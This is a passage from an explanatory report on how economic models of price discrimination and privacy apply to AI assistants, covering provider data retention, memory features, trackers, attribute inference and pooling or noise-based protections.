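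A seller may also learn something other than taste. In *Privacy in Search Markets*, Marstaller (2026) studies shoppers who visit competing sellers one at a time. The sellers learn how hard it is for each shopper to keep looking, for example from their clicks, but not how much the shopper likes a product. They charge more to people who find it hard to shop around. When sellers can't tell shoppers apart, they set one price based on the group's average sensitivity to price. If they would have charged one shopper $10 and another $50, the single price is about $17, well below the $30 average. The first shopper then pays about $7 more, and the second about $33 less.

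This argument for ignorance works if everyone shops whether prices are personalized or common. With personalized prices, the people who find searching hardest may not shop at all. A common price brings some of them back, but they are less sensitive to price, so their return raises the price for everyone and can reduce shoppers' total surplus. Marstaller finds that this total is highest when sellers learn only whether a person's search cost is above or below a certain level, even though the people above it don't shop.

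### When a second firm sees the purchase

*Information Revelation and Privacy Protection* (Argenziano and Bonatti, 2020) models a buyer who deals with two firms in turn. The first firm may pass the second a record of what the buyer did. Each firm sets a price and a quality, and the buyer chooses how much to buy. If price matters most at the second firm, a buyer who looks keen will get a worse deal there, so buyers purchase less than they want at the first firm. If quality matters most, a keen buyer will get a better product that more than makes up for its higher price, so buyers purchase more than they want at the first firm to look keen.

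Suppose, for example, that quality is irrelevant at both firms. The first unit is worth $100 to the average buyer, and each further unit is worth $1 less. Without data sharing, the first firm charges $50 and sells 50 units. If it shares data, buyers hold back so much that it cuts its price to $25 and still sells only 25 units. Its revenue drops from $2,500 to $625. If buyers' valuations have a standard deviation of $10, the second firm gains only $25 from the data. The buyer's surplus over both purchases rises from $2,600 to about $2,860, because the discount at the first firm outweighs the worse deal at the second.

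Argenziano and Bonatti use the model to compare four sets of rules, based on European and Californian privacy law:

- **No regulation.** The first firm always shares the data. Once the buyer has paid, even $25 for the record is extra income, although the firm would have been far better off with a binding promise not to share.
- **Transparency.** The firm has to say beforehand whether it will share, which lets it commit. In the example it chooses not to, the price returns to $50, and the buyer loses about $260. In other cases transparency prevents sharing that would have hurt the buyer, so its overall effect is ambiguous.
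- **Transparency and consent.** Sharing now requires the buyer's permission as well. Buyers can veto harmful sharing, so they do at least as well as under transparency alone. However, they can't force a firm to share when only they would benefit.
- **Consent without discrimination.** The first firm also has to offer the same terms to people who refuse. This makes buyers worse off than they would be under the simpler consent rule.

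The last result is surprising, since the rule is meant to make refusal a real choice. Suppose quality matters very slightly more than price at the second firm, so the average buyer gains about $1 there if it recognizes them. Looking keen costs them about 50 cents at the first firm, so consenting seems sensible. But the first firm expects them to buy more and raises its price by 50 cents, which costs them about $25 on 50 units. They would refuse if that brought back the old price, but the no-discrimination rule makes the firm charge the same price whether they consent or not.

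The case for consent in this model assumes a buyer who foresees how both firms will respond. It also assumes that the choice reveals nothing, since the buyer makes it before knowing how keen they will be. Opting out later can reveal a buyer's preferences. *Privacy and Personalization in a Dynamic Model* (Chen, 2025) models a seller whose products differ in style and buyers whose tastes lie along a line. The seller first offers two products, then a single one chosen for each buyer. If buyers can't hide what they bought first, the seller learns only which half of the line they are on. If they can hide it, those in the middle third do so, because the product designed for their half doesn't suit them well. The seller can then infer that buyers who hide are in the middle, so it targets three groups instead of two and charges more for the better fit. Buyers' average surplus from the second sale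 falls by more than half, and only the middle ninth of them gain.

### Bans and enforceable promises

Lawmakers could also ban data sales, but sellers that earn money from data may charge less for their products to attract more buyers. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) compares three legal regimes. In the first, nobody can enforce a promise to keep data private, so the seller sells the record of every purchase. In the second, the law bans selling this data. In the third, promises are enforceable, so the seller can offer a private version of the product and a cheaper version whose buyers let it sell their data.

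In their model, a third party that purchases a buyer's record uses it more intensively the more it thinks the buyer would pay for the product. The buyer loses α + β*θ* per unit of intensity, where *θ* is what they would pay. Dworczak and colleagues call β the "privacy β". It is positive if buyers who would pay more also lose more from data use, for instance because the third party overcharges people who want its own product. It can be negative if people who would pay little tend to be poor and the data expose them to worse credit or insurance terms.

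When β is positive, the seller can sell only one kind of record, which lumps together everyone whose data it sells. The third party would make the most use of a record that identified a keen buyer. Keen buyers are also the most eager to avoid that use, so they would choose whichever option made them look less keen. When β is negative, keen buyers will accept heavier use of their data in return for a bigger discount, so the seller can sell records that reveal each buyer's type.

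To keep its least keen customer, a seller with detailed records has to cut its price by as much as that customer loses from data use. Keener buyers get the same discount. They come out ahead if β is negative, because the same data use harms them less, but they lose more than the discount gives them if β is positive.

The seller may cut its price further to gain customers whose data it can sell. Suppose valuations are evenly spread from $0 to $100, α is 0 and β is 0.2. Under a ban, the seller charges $50. If it can sell data, each record brings in about $51, so it lowers the price to about $37. Data use reduces the product's value to each buyer by about 14%. A buyer who values the product at $50 is $6 better off than under the ban, while one who values it at $100 is about $1 worse off. Only the 6% of buyers with the highest valuations prefer the ban. Enforceable promises make no difference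 in this example, because the data are so valuable that the seller doesn't offer a private version.

| | Keen buyers lose more from data use (small positive β) | Keen buyers lose less from data use (negative β) |
|---|---|---|
| No enforceable promises | Seller sells one pooled record | Seller sells records that reveal each type |
| Enforceable promises | Keenest buyers may pay extra for privacy | Less keen buyers may choose privacy, others get discounts |
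| Regime that no buyer prefers to enforceable promises | No enforceable promises | Ban |
| Regime that the keenest buyers may prefer to enforceable promises | Ban | No enforceable promises |

Enforceable promises never hurt the seller, because it can use them to copy either of the other regimes. When β is positive and large, they can leave some buyers worse off even than they would be without enforceable promises, because the seller may shut out less keen customers to charge others more for privacy.

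Dworczak and colleagues suggest a way to choose between enforceable promises and a ban without measuring anyone's tastes. When β is positive, every buyer does at least as well with enforceable promises as with a ban if the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. If it costs more, the keenest buyers would prefer the ban. When β is negative, everyone does at least as well with enforceable promises as without them if the promises don't raise the price of the cheapest version of the product.

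### Conditions that favor ignorance

In these models, buyers benefit from a seller's ignorance when the seller would charge a low price without the information. If it would charge everyone a high price, ignorance only ensures that keen buyers pay it. The case for ignorance is also stronger when the seller can use what it knows only to raise prices. But in Argenziano and Bonatti's model, being recognized by the second firm benefits the average buyer once quality matters more than price.

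Buyers who expect to be tracked get an early discount that makes up for it. A binding promise not to track them removes that discount, which is why transparency can make them worse off. Buyers who don't expect tracking get no such discount, so they have more to gain from the promise.

Finally, a seller's ignorance can hurt buyers as a group if it changes who buys. A ban on data sales can raise the price above what less keen buyers will pay, and hiding shoppers' search costs from the seller can bring in shoppers whose presence raises the price for others. The buyers whom ignorance protects are often those willing to pay the most, who are also the richest if willingness to pay rises with income.

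## What assistant providers collect, keep and infer

In the models so far, a seller learns about a buyer from a purchase, a refusal or a few clicks. An assistant's provider can learn far more, because users tell it what they want in their own words and often explain why. When the traveler who mentioned a bonus in March asks for a flight in June, the bonus can affect the answer through the stored conversation, a note saved from it or the traveler's email account. The provider could close each of these routes, but closing one leaves the others open.

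### The message and what arrives with it

The provider's computers have to process the March message to answer it, and they also receive details that the traveler didn't type. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the user's IP address, browser, device, time zone and general location. Advertisers may also give OpenAI information, such as what a user has bought from them.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says the company always collects the location of Gemini assistant users because it needs one to answer questions about things like the weather. Before storing the location with the chat, Google replaces it with a general area of more than 3 square kilometers and at least 1,000 users. A provider can therefore use a detail to answer a question and keep only a less precise version. It may still be able to infer something about a user's wealth from that version, since an area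 of that size can be an expensive neighborhood.

It is harder for a provider to avoid receiving the message itself. Meta has tried with Incognito Chat, a mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app that it announced in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. Meta says that it processes these chats in a secure environment where even Meta can't see them, and that they disappear by default. The model still reads the message there and can use the bonus in its answer, but if the technology works as described, Meta can't look at the text or keep it.

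### Stored conversations

OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It then erases them from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the user's account. The legal exception applied in 2025, when a court hearing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT data it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI published a notice explaining the order to its users.

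Anthropic, the company behind Claude, also erases deleted chats within 30 days, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets longer periods for some of them. Anthropic can keep a chat for two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy. If users send feedback on a conversation, Anthropic keeps data from it for five years.

Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. The 3-month setting would remove a message from early March before a flight search in late June, but the default wouldn't. Any of these companies could choose a shorter default, but users would then lose old conversations they might want to reread.

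Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that, from December 16, 2025, Meta would use chats with Meta AI to choose the ads and recommendations in people's feeds. According to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), the revised Facebook policy covers prompts, responses and feedback. It also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, so a friend could reveal the traveler's bonus. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes.

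### Temporary chats

All four companies offer chats that stay out of the user's history. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes (*Temporary chat in ChatGPT*), Anthropic keeps one for 30 days by default (*Use incognito chats*), and Google keeps one for 72 hours. None of these three companies trains models on such chats while they remain temporary.

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users choose whether to personalize a temporary chat. Users make the choice before their first message and can't change it afterward, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). A personalized temporary chat can use existing memories, plugins and custom instructions but doesn't create new memories. The non-personalized version is the default. Two days after the change, Zahn (2026), writing for the technology site Notebookcheck, found that a free account in Germany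 offered both options.

A temporary chat therefore no longer guarantees a fresh start. In June, a personalized temporary chat could use the March bonus to recommend a flight, but it would not save any memory for September. If the chat were not personalized, it would not use the bonus unless the traveler mentioned it again there.

The August change also lets users save a temporary chat, which turns it into an ordinary one. If memory is on, ChatGPT can then use the conversation to personalize later answers, even if it began without personalization. OpenAI isn't breaking a promise, because the user chooses to save the chat. Anthropic makes a stronger commitment by not letting anyone convert an incognito chat into an ordinary one, so no one can later persuade the user to do it. Claude also doesn't use its memory in incognito chats, though it still has access to the preferences users have written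 in their profiles.

### What memory saves

A memory feature saves information from one conversation and supplies it to the model in later ones when it seems relevant. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now saves notes during conversations instead of summarizing them afterward. The bonus could therefore be in memory by the time the traveler opens the next chat.

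ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users can read a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may leave out details and sources that ChatGPT can use. A user who finds no mention of a bonus in the summary therefore can't tell whether ChatGPT can use that information, much as the buyers couldn't tell whether a seller was tracking them.

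Providers differ in what they won't save. By default, Anthropic does not save information about topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity, but users can choose to have it saved. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. Google says that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize answers when its memory is on.

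Anthropic's lists don't name income or spending habits, although the first also covers "other similar areas". The omission is understandable, since people usually worry more about revealing a diagnosis than their taste in hotels. But a merchant estimating how much someone will pay would learn more from that person's bonus than from their account number.

### A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Each had held at least 100 conversations and used ChatGPT for at least 90 days. The participants requested copies of their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them to the researchers. ChatGPT had saved memories about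 65 of them, totalling 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations.

Dash and colleagues searched the user's message for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" to work out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each entry. They found an explicit request behind 84 entries, or 4%, and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT. A keyword search will miss some requests, but the figure seems about right, as *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and classed 95% as automatic. OpenAI's rules allowed this because the company had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

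The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents of every entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries, and 7% contained data in the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health. Two of the researchers also labeled 100 entries by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time, so the 28% is a rough estimate. The share that legally counts as personal data may be higher, because the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person and ChatGPT attaches each memory to someone's account.

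GPT-4o also checked each entry for mental states, using seven categories from psychology that include emotions, beliefs and desires. It found at least one in 52% of entries, and it agreed with the researchers 93% of the time on this task. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, but most were less intimate than the researchers' phrase "psychological insights" might suggest. Desires, which include preferences, wishes and goals, were by far the most common category, appearing in 73% of the entries where GPT-4o found a mental state.

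A seller would be most interested in those desires. They appeared in about 38% of all memories, and 97% of participants had at least one on record. Many of these entries directly state part of a buyer's type, which economists treat as something a seller has to work out from behavior. The memories of 62% of participants also included details of economic identity.

Most memories stayed close to what the user had written. GPT-4o rated 77% as stated directly or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported, although it didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." If ChatGPT had saved only what people told it, about three-quarters of the memories would still exist, so a promise not to infer would have prevented far fewer of them than a promise not to save any.

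The participants were volunteers who used ChatGPT heavily, and nearly three-quarters were men, so other users' memories may look different. ChatGPT's memory has also changed. OpenAI now offers a version that continually updates a broader summary, and calls the older list of separate entries "legacy saved memories".

### Connected accounts and training

The traveler might never mention the bonus, but if they connect their email so that the assistant can find a booking, it may come across a message about the bonus from their employer. In the Chicago test, a few emails were enough to change which seat the agent recommended. If the user disconnects the account, ChatGPT can no longer read it, but OpenAI doesn't delete the conversations that already used its contents.

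Anthropic's Personal Finance feature lets users link financial accounts to Claude. Anthropic has designed Claude not to save anything to memory from chats where it has used those accounts, and not to search those chats later. This commitment only limits what Claude keeps, since it can still use an account balance for the rest of the conversation. A provider could go further and limit what the assistant opens, for example by letting it read only emails from airlines when the user asks about a flight.

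Companies can also use conversations to train new models. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI does this by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but users can opt out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep their chats in its training systems, without identifying details, for up to five years. Google trains on Gemini chats while the Keep activity setting is on.

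Training poses a different problem from memory. It makes small adjustments to a model based on enormous amounts of text, and it doesn't normally store a record of an individual user that the model can look up later. But it can teach the model how people who have just received a bonus tend to write and what they ask for next. Opting out does little to prevent this, because the model can learn the same patterns from people who didn't opt out and apply them to someone who did.

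### What remains after a user deletes a chat

Suppose the traveler has second thoughts and deletes the March conversation. The bonus may still exist in several other places.

| Where the bonus may remain | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| A saved memory in ChatGPT | It stays until the user deletes it separately, and OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days more |
| A memory entry in Claude | It stays until the user deletes it, which they can do only while memory is on |
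| A file saved to ChatGPT's Library | It stays until the user deletes the file |
| A Gemini chat that a human reviewer has read | Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account |
| A connected email account | It stays there, and the assistant may read it again while the account is connected |
| A Claude model already trained on the chat | Anthropic doesn't remove the chat from finished models or from training already under way |

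The reviewed copy at Google is probably the least useful for steering this traveler, because Google has separated it from their account. The memories are the most useful, since the software saved them to personalize later answers. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, OpenAI tells users to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information and any other source that contains it. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source, so a user could easily think the information is gone when it isn't.

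Google, by contrast, tells users that deleting a past chat stops Gemini from using it to personalize answers. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's memory page, Claude's older memory feature also dropped deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours, while the new one kept the entries made from them.

Anthropic has also changed its rules for organizations. In August, if a company's administrator turned memory off, Anthropic immediately deleted every employee's entries. By November, Anthropic was keeping those entries, and employees couldn't view or delete them while memory was off. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, such as preventing an administrator from deleting everyone's entries by accident, but a user who relied on the August rule would have been protected for only about three months.

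### Trackers run by other companies

Even a provider that keeps very little data can let other companies learn about its users. Many websites and apps include third-party code that measures traffic or helps target ads, and this code can send information to the company that supplies it. The traveler's situation then resembles Doval and Skreta's two-firm model, in which a downstream seller can see what the buyer did upstream.

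In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, including researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid, audited the websites of nine assistants and the Android apps of the eight that had one. They found 44 outside organizations across the services, including at least one advertising or tracking company on every service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps passed on material from conversations, such as titles, web addresses, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that could link it to a particular user.

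A chat's title can reveal a lot by itself, because the assistant usually writes it to summarize the chat. A web address can reveal even more. Oliveira and colleagues found that several providers let anyone with the address of certain conversations open them, so a tracker that received the address could access the whole conversation. Some trackers started only after a user accepted non-essential cookies.

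None of this proves that a tracking company has read anyone's chats. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* describes an earlier IMDEA disclosure about ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. ndurner's *LeakyLM* criticized that disclosure's framing as too dramatic and pointed out that the researchers themselves had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. According to ndurner, only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity leaked an address that could have given a tracker access to the content.

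Other researchers have since found more direct exposure. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) analyzed the network traffic of 20 popular chatbots and found third-party code in 17. A few chatbots sent the full text of conversations to companies whose software records what happens on a user's screen. For chatbots with a private mode, the researchers saw no user's identity or conversation reach a third party. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) made similar measurements on 42 platforms by submitting planted prompts and tracing the conversation data that reached trackers back to the user's actions.

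Trackers are probably the easiest form of data collection for a provider to stop. An assistant can answer a traveler's questions about flights without sending them to an analytics company. The provider could therefore remove outside code from its chat pages, though it would lose some information about how people use its product and how well its advertising works.

### How a model infers what the user didn't say

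A provider could close all of these routes and its assistant could still guess that the traveler is well off. Language models learn to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, and to do this well they have to learn which kinds of people tend to write which kinds of things. The same associations let them infer what a person is like from what that person writes.

Staab and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as the writer's age, location and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter who never names their city complains about waiting at an intersection to make a "hook turn", and the model infers that they live in Melbourne, where this unusual maneuver is common.

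Most clues are weaker than a mention of a hook turn, but they add up. Suppose one user in ten is wealthy, and wealthy users are three times as likely as others to mention skiing, a private school or a boat. If a user mentions one of these, the chance that they are wealthy rises from 10% to 25%. A second clue raises it to 50% and a third to 75%, assuming that the clues are unrelated among people of similar wealth. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its guesses can improve in a similar way as it gets more text. The seller in Doval and Skreta's model also updates its estimate of a buyer's type this way, but from only one purchase.

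The model processes the earlier conversation each time it writes a reply, up to a length limit. If the traveler mentions a boat at the beginning and asks for a flight at the end, the boat can influence the recommendation even if the software never saves a note that the traveler is wealthy. There may be no such note for the provider to delete or for the user to find in their settings.

A 2025 study described by UC Davis tested assistants that people already use, built into web browsers. To suggest that a user was rich, the researchers visited about ten pages advertising vintage cars worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, then asked the assistant, "Am I rich?" Monica and Sider used what they had learned to personalize answers both on those pages and elsewhere. HARPA.AI did so only on those pages, and Perplexity and TinaMind didn't do it at all. The differences suggest that providers have some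 control over this kind of profiling. However, a direct question reveals only the guesses an assistant states. An assistant that declines to answer might still act on its guess, for example by recommending a more expensive flight.

OpenAI makes a limited promise about inference. In the part of its policy that covers US state laws, it says it doesn't process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." Information about a boat isn't sensitive data in the usual legal sense, and a model that uses it to recommend a flight does so for the purpose of answering a question. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise while ChatGPT still showed the traveler the more expensive seat first.

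A provider that stops creating memories but keeps the chats could still infer much of the same information later. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved a memory from about 9% of the messages, and GPT-4o found personal data in about 61% of the rest. The researchers then trained openly available models to imitate ChatGPT's memory feature, using about 87 examples from five users. On average, the imitations scored about 0.6 for similarity in meaning to the real entries, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also found that saving a memory from every message would have revealed even more sensitive information.

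## Why pooling is harder when users speak freely

Doval and Skreta's seller learns about a buyer only from which printer the buyer chooses, so offering fewer printers limits what the seller can learn. A user of an assistant has usually explained what they want, and often why, before the assistant offers any options, so offering fewer options can't hide that information.

### Adding a conversation to the two examples

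Doval and Skreta's model contains no conversation, but their printer and ink examples can easily include one. Suppose each buyer chats with the seller before buying, and the chat reveals one fact about the buyer's type *θ*. Everyone still sees the same printers at the same prices, and the seller uses the chat only to set the price of ink.

When *v*_L is 0.8, the seller without a chat keeps ink cheap for buyers with *θ* from 0.686 to 0.914 by selling them all the same printer, which keeps their average *θ* at 0.8. If a chat reveals whether *θ* is above 0.8, every buyer above 0.8 will pay 1 for ink whatever printers the seller offers, because any group of these buyers has an average above 0.8. Buyers from 0.8 to 0.914 therefore lose the protection they had from sharing a printer with buyers below 0.8.

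Buyers above 0.914 were already paying 1 for ink, but they lose their 0.183 discount on printers because they can no longer get cheaper ink by switching to the mid-range model. Everyone above 0.8 ends up between 0.17 and 0.18 worse off. Looking ahead no longer helps these buyers because they can't avoid recognition, and the seller goes back to offering its full range at the usual prices, as it did when buyers were short-sighted.

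When *v*_L is 0.4, the seller without a chat doesn't sell printers to buyers with types below 0.8, because their average type of 0.4 is just high enough to keep the price of ink at 1. Suppose the chat reveals whether *θ* is below 0.5. Buyers below 0.5 have an average type of 0.25, so the seller can't keep the ink price at 1 for all of them. At most, it could keep that price for types from 0.3 to 0.5, whose average is 0.4. But the seller can't separate them from the rest, because nobody below 0.5 buys a printer and everyone would claim to belong to the group with cheaper ink, so the price falls to 0.4 for all buyers below 0.5.

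Buyers above 0.5 gain too. The seller will charge them 1 for ink no matter how it groups them, so it no longer needs to stop selling the cheaper printers. Buyers from 0.5 to 0.8 can buy a printer again, and those above 0.8 pay 0.09 less for theirs. In this example, the chat makes nobody worse off.

| | Price of ink | Buyers' average surplus | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*_L = 0.8, no chat | 0.8 up to type 0.914, then 1 | 0.143 | 0.879 |
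| *v*_L = 0.8, chat reveals whether *θ* is above 0.8 | 0.8 up to type 0.8, then 1 | 0.106 | 0.903 |
| *v*_L = 0.4, no chat | 1 | 0.015 | 0.565 |
| *v*_L = 0.4, chat reveals whether *θ* is below 0.5 | 0.4 up to type 0.5, then 1 | 0.117 | 0.658 |

The seller gains in both examples, but whether buyers gain depends on how pooling affected the price of ink. Pooling kept ink cheap for some keen buyers in the first example and expensive for everyone in the second.

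An assistant could also use the chat when it makes its first offer. If the seller in the first example priced printers separately for the two groups, a printer of quality 0.6 would cost 0.48 for keen buyers (those above 0.8) and 0.33 for everyone else. Each keen buyer would lose another 0.09.

All this assumes that buyers talk as they normally would. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) drops that assumption and models two friends who decide how often to discuss a new product online. Friends with the same tastes enjoy talking about it, so a seller that sees two friends talk a lot can use one's purchase to set the other's price. Only keen buyers tend to hold back, and doing so can leave them worse off, while the seller's revenue hardly changes. Holding back from an assistant has a more direct downside for the user, because the assistant then knows less about what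 they need.

### What complete pooling would cost

To keep printer purchases from revealing anything, the seller would have to give everyone the same printer. In Doval and Skreta's solution, that is the printer meant for the average type, 0.5. The formula 2*θ* − 1 gives this printer a quality of zero, so complete pooling would leave everyone with a useless printer.

But the zero comes from the pursuit of profit. The least keen buyer would pay nothing for any printer, so a printer that everyone takes has to be free, and a seller won't spend money on its quality. A seller that cared only about total benefit would give everyone a quality of 0.5. Value minus cost would then average 0.125, which is three-quarters of the 0.167 possible if each buyer got the quality that suited them best.

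Much of an assistant's service is fitting its answers to the user. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) divides what determines a person's decisions into a part common to everyone, a part shared with similar people and a personal part. In their model, the personal part both makes personalization valuable and exposes the user. If that is right, a provider can't give up the knowledge that exposes users without also losing the knowledge that makes personalization valuable. The measurements below suggest that value and exposure don't always go together.

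### The same answer to the same request

The simplest way to pool an assistant's users is to answer from the current request alone, without memory, a profile or connected accounts. Two people who type the same words then get the same answer, apart from random variation.

But this doesn't keep the provider ignorant the way a narrow range of printers does, because the provider still reads the request, and people rarely type the same words. The provider can already tell a traveler who asks for a flight "with a decent lounge" from one who asks for the cheapest seat. To pool these travelers as Doval and Skreta's seller does, the provider would have to restrict what they can say, for instance by replacing the text box with a form that has fields only for a date and a destination.

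Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much users lose when everyone gets the same treatment. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how much tastes vary. They then simulated users and predicted how often each would prefer a tailored answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. A figure of 50% would mean tailoring made no difference.

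| How the platform answers | Predicted share preferring it to the best single model |
|---|---|
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
| Gives each user the one model that suits them best | 55% |
| Picks the best of ten models' answers for this particular user | 65% |
| Tells Gemini 2.5 Pro what this user likes | 68% |

The first row shows what a platform can achieve if it treats everyone who sends the same request alike. Most of the benefit comes from knowing the user. The platform can learn enough from 40 of the user's choices between pairs of answers to close 58% of the gap between the first and third rows. But these figures are predictions from older models' answers, and they assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one request to the next.

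Nearly all the gain in the last row came from links, emoji, tables and length. A merchant could learn very little from these preferences about what someone would pay for a flight. An assistant could learn that a user likes short answers with tables and still know nothing about their bonus, so usefulness and exposure are easier to separate here than Chen and colleagues' model implies. Separating them would be harder for a request such as a flight search, where a good answer depends on the user's budget.

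Uniform answers can also serve some people much worse than others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models for advice on health and money, then had another model rate the answers for safety. Without information about the user, this judge rated the answers 5 out of 7, or "safe". When the researchers told it that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of poverty, isolation and illness, its ratings of the same answers averaged only 3. Including as many as five facts about the user in the question didn't fully close the gap. The exact scores depend on the judge, which the researchers didn't check against human experts, but a uniform answer probably fits people in unusual difficulty worst.

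For many questions, users lose nothing by getting a uniform answer. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly explained the difference between GDP and GNP but added "Given your background as a retired police officer". In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the profile, and still did in 54.8% when it could.

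*UXBench Pro* also found that a profile adds less once the conversation has revealed what the user is like. A provider therefore loses less by forgetting its users between conversations, but forgetting also protects them less, because a long conversation can reveal much of the same information again.

### A few preset modes

A provider could let users pick from a short public list of modes, such as brief or detailed, and treat everyone in a mode the same way. This is the closest equivalent to offering a narrow range of printers. The provider learns which mode a user picked, but the choice doesn't distinguish that user from others in the same mode.

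In the printer model, two modes are enough to provide most of the possible benefit. If half the buyers took a printer of quality 0.25 and half took one of quality 0.75, the average benefit would be 0.156 out of a possible 0.167. The better printer's buyers would have an average type of 0.75, so when *v*_L is 0.8 they would still get the cheaper ink. If buyers were split into three equal groups instead, the keenest third would lose the cheaper ink, because their average type is 0.83.

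Tastes in answers vary in more ways than tastes in printers, and they depend on the question. Fradkin and colleagues' second row is a fair guide to what a single choice of mode can achieve. In that row, each user gets one of ten models for all their requests. Although 53% of users would get a different model from the one that is best on average, the win rate is only 55%. Letting users set several features separately should work better. Four on-off switches for links, emoji, tables and length allow 16 combinations, so a service with a million users would average 62,500 people per combination.

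Providers could also train a small set of models to represent the range of opinion among their users. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a method meant to make the models disagree about which of two answers is better as often as people do. This would avoid fitting every answer to an average user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a user may resemble no real group.

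How much a mode reveals about a user depends on its purpose. A switch that turns tables on or off is harmless, but choosing a mode called "luxury travel" reveals nearly everything a merchant wants to know. In either mode, the provider can still read what the user types.

### Personalization by group

A provider can assign users to groups of similar people, rather than asking them to pick a mode, and tailor answers to each group. It then needs to keep only the group's label and can discard the individual's history. But a person or program must first read that history to choose the group. If this happens on the provider's computers, the provider has already learned everything in the history it is supposed to discard.

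Being grouped with others doesn't guarantee better terms. When *v*_L is 0.8, a seller that knows only that a buyer belongs to the group from 0.7 to 1 will charge 1 for ink, since the group's average is 0.85. A buyer of type 0.75 would have paid 0.8 if the seller had known their exact type. Widening the group to start at 0.6 lowers the average to 0.8, so everyone in it can get ink for 0.8. Protecting keen users therefore requires wide groups, which fit each member less well.

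There is less evidence on how useful groups are. *ClusterRAG* (2026) gives a language model material from both the user and similar users, and it outperformed versions with no personalization on three tasks. That doesn't show how well the group's material would work alone. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) tested messages adapted to the recipient's personality traits and found no detectable link between adapting a message and how people rated it. People who received more of the adapted messages reported fewer negative feelings overall, but they may have differed in other ways. Traits that sort people neatly into groups may not be the ones that matter for a particular answer.

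### Adding noise

Differential privacy puts a numerical limit on what an output can reveal. Changing the protected information can multiply or divide the probability of any output by at most *e*^ε, where ε is set in advance. Seeing the output can therefore change someone's odds about the protected information by no more than that factor. This is an approximate form of pooling, because users with different tastes get overlapping rather than identical treatment.

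Suppose an assistant has four modes and picks the best one for the user half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Any mode is three times as likely to appear for a user it suits as for one it doesn't, so seeing it can at most triple an observer's odds that it suits the user. If the assistant picks the best mode 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the factor rises to 27.

The first printer example shows when this is enough. Before the chat, the odds that a buyer's type is above 0.8 are 1 to 4. The seller will charge 1 for ink only if the odds are more than 4 to 1, so with no other information, it will keep the lower price after any signal that changes the odds by a factor of 16 or less. A mode that is right half the time stays well within this limit, but one that is right 90% of the time exceeds it. Three separate choices that are each right half the time can also exceed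 it, because together they can change the odds by a factor of 27.

Strict differential privacy conflicts with personalization, because personalized answers should differ between users. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) describes a common workaround, joint differential privacy, which leaves the answers a user receives out of that user's guarantee. Other users then can't learn much about that person, even if they pool what they know. But the provider also sees those answers, so joint differential privacy doesn't stop the provider from steering the user.

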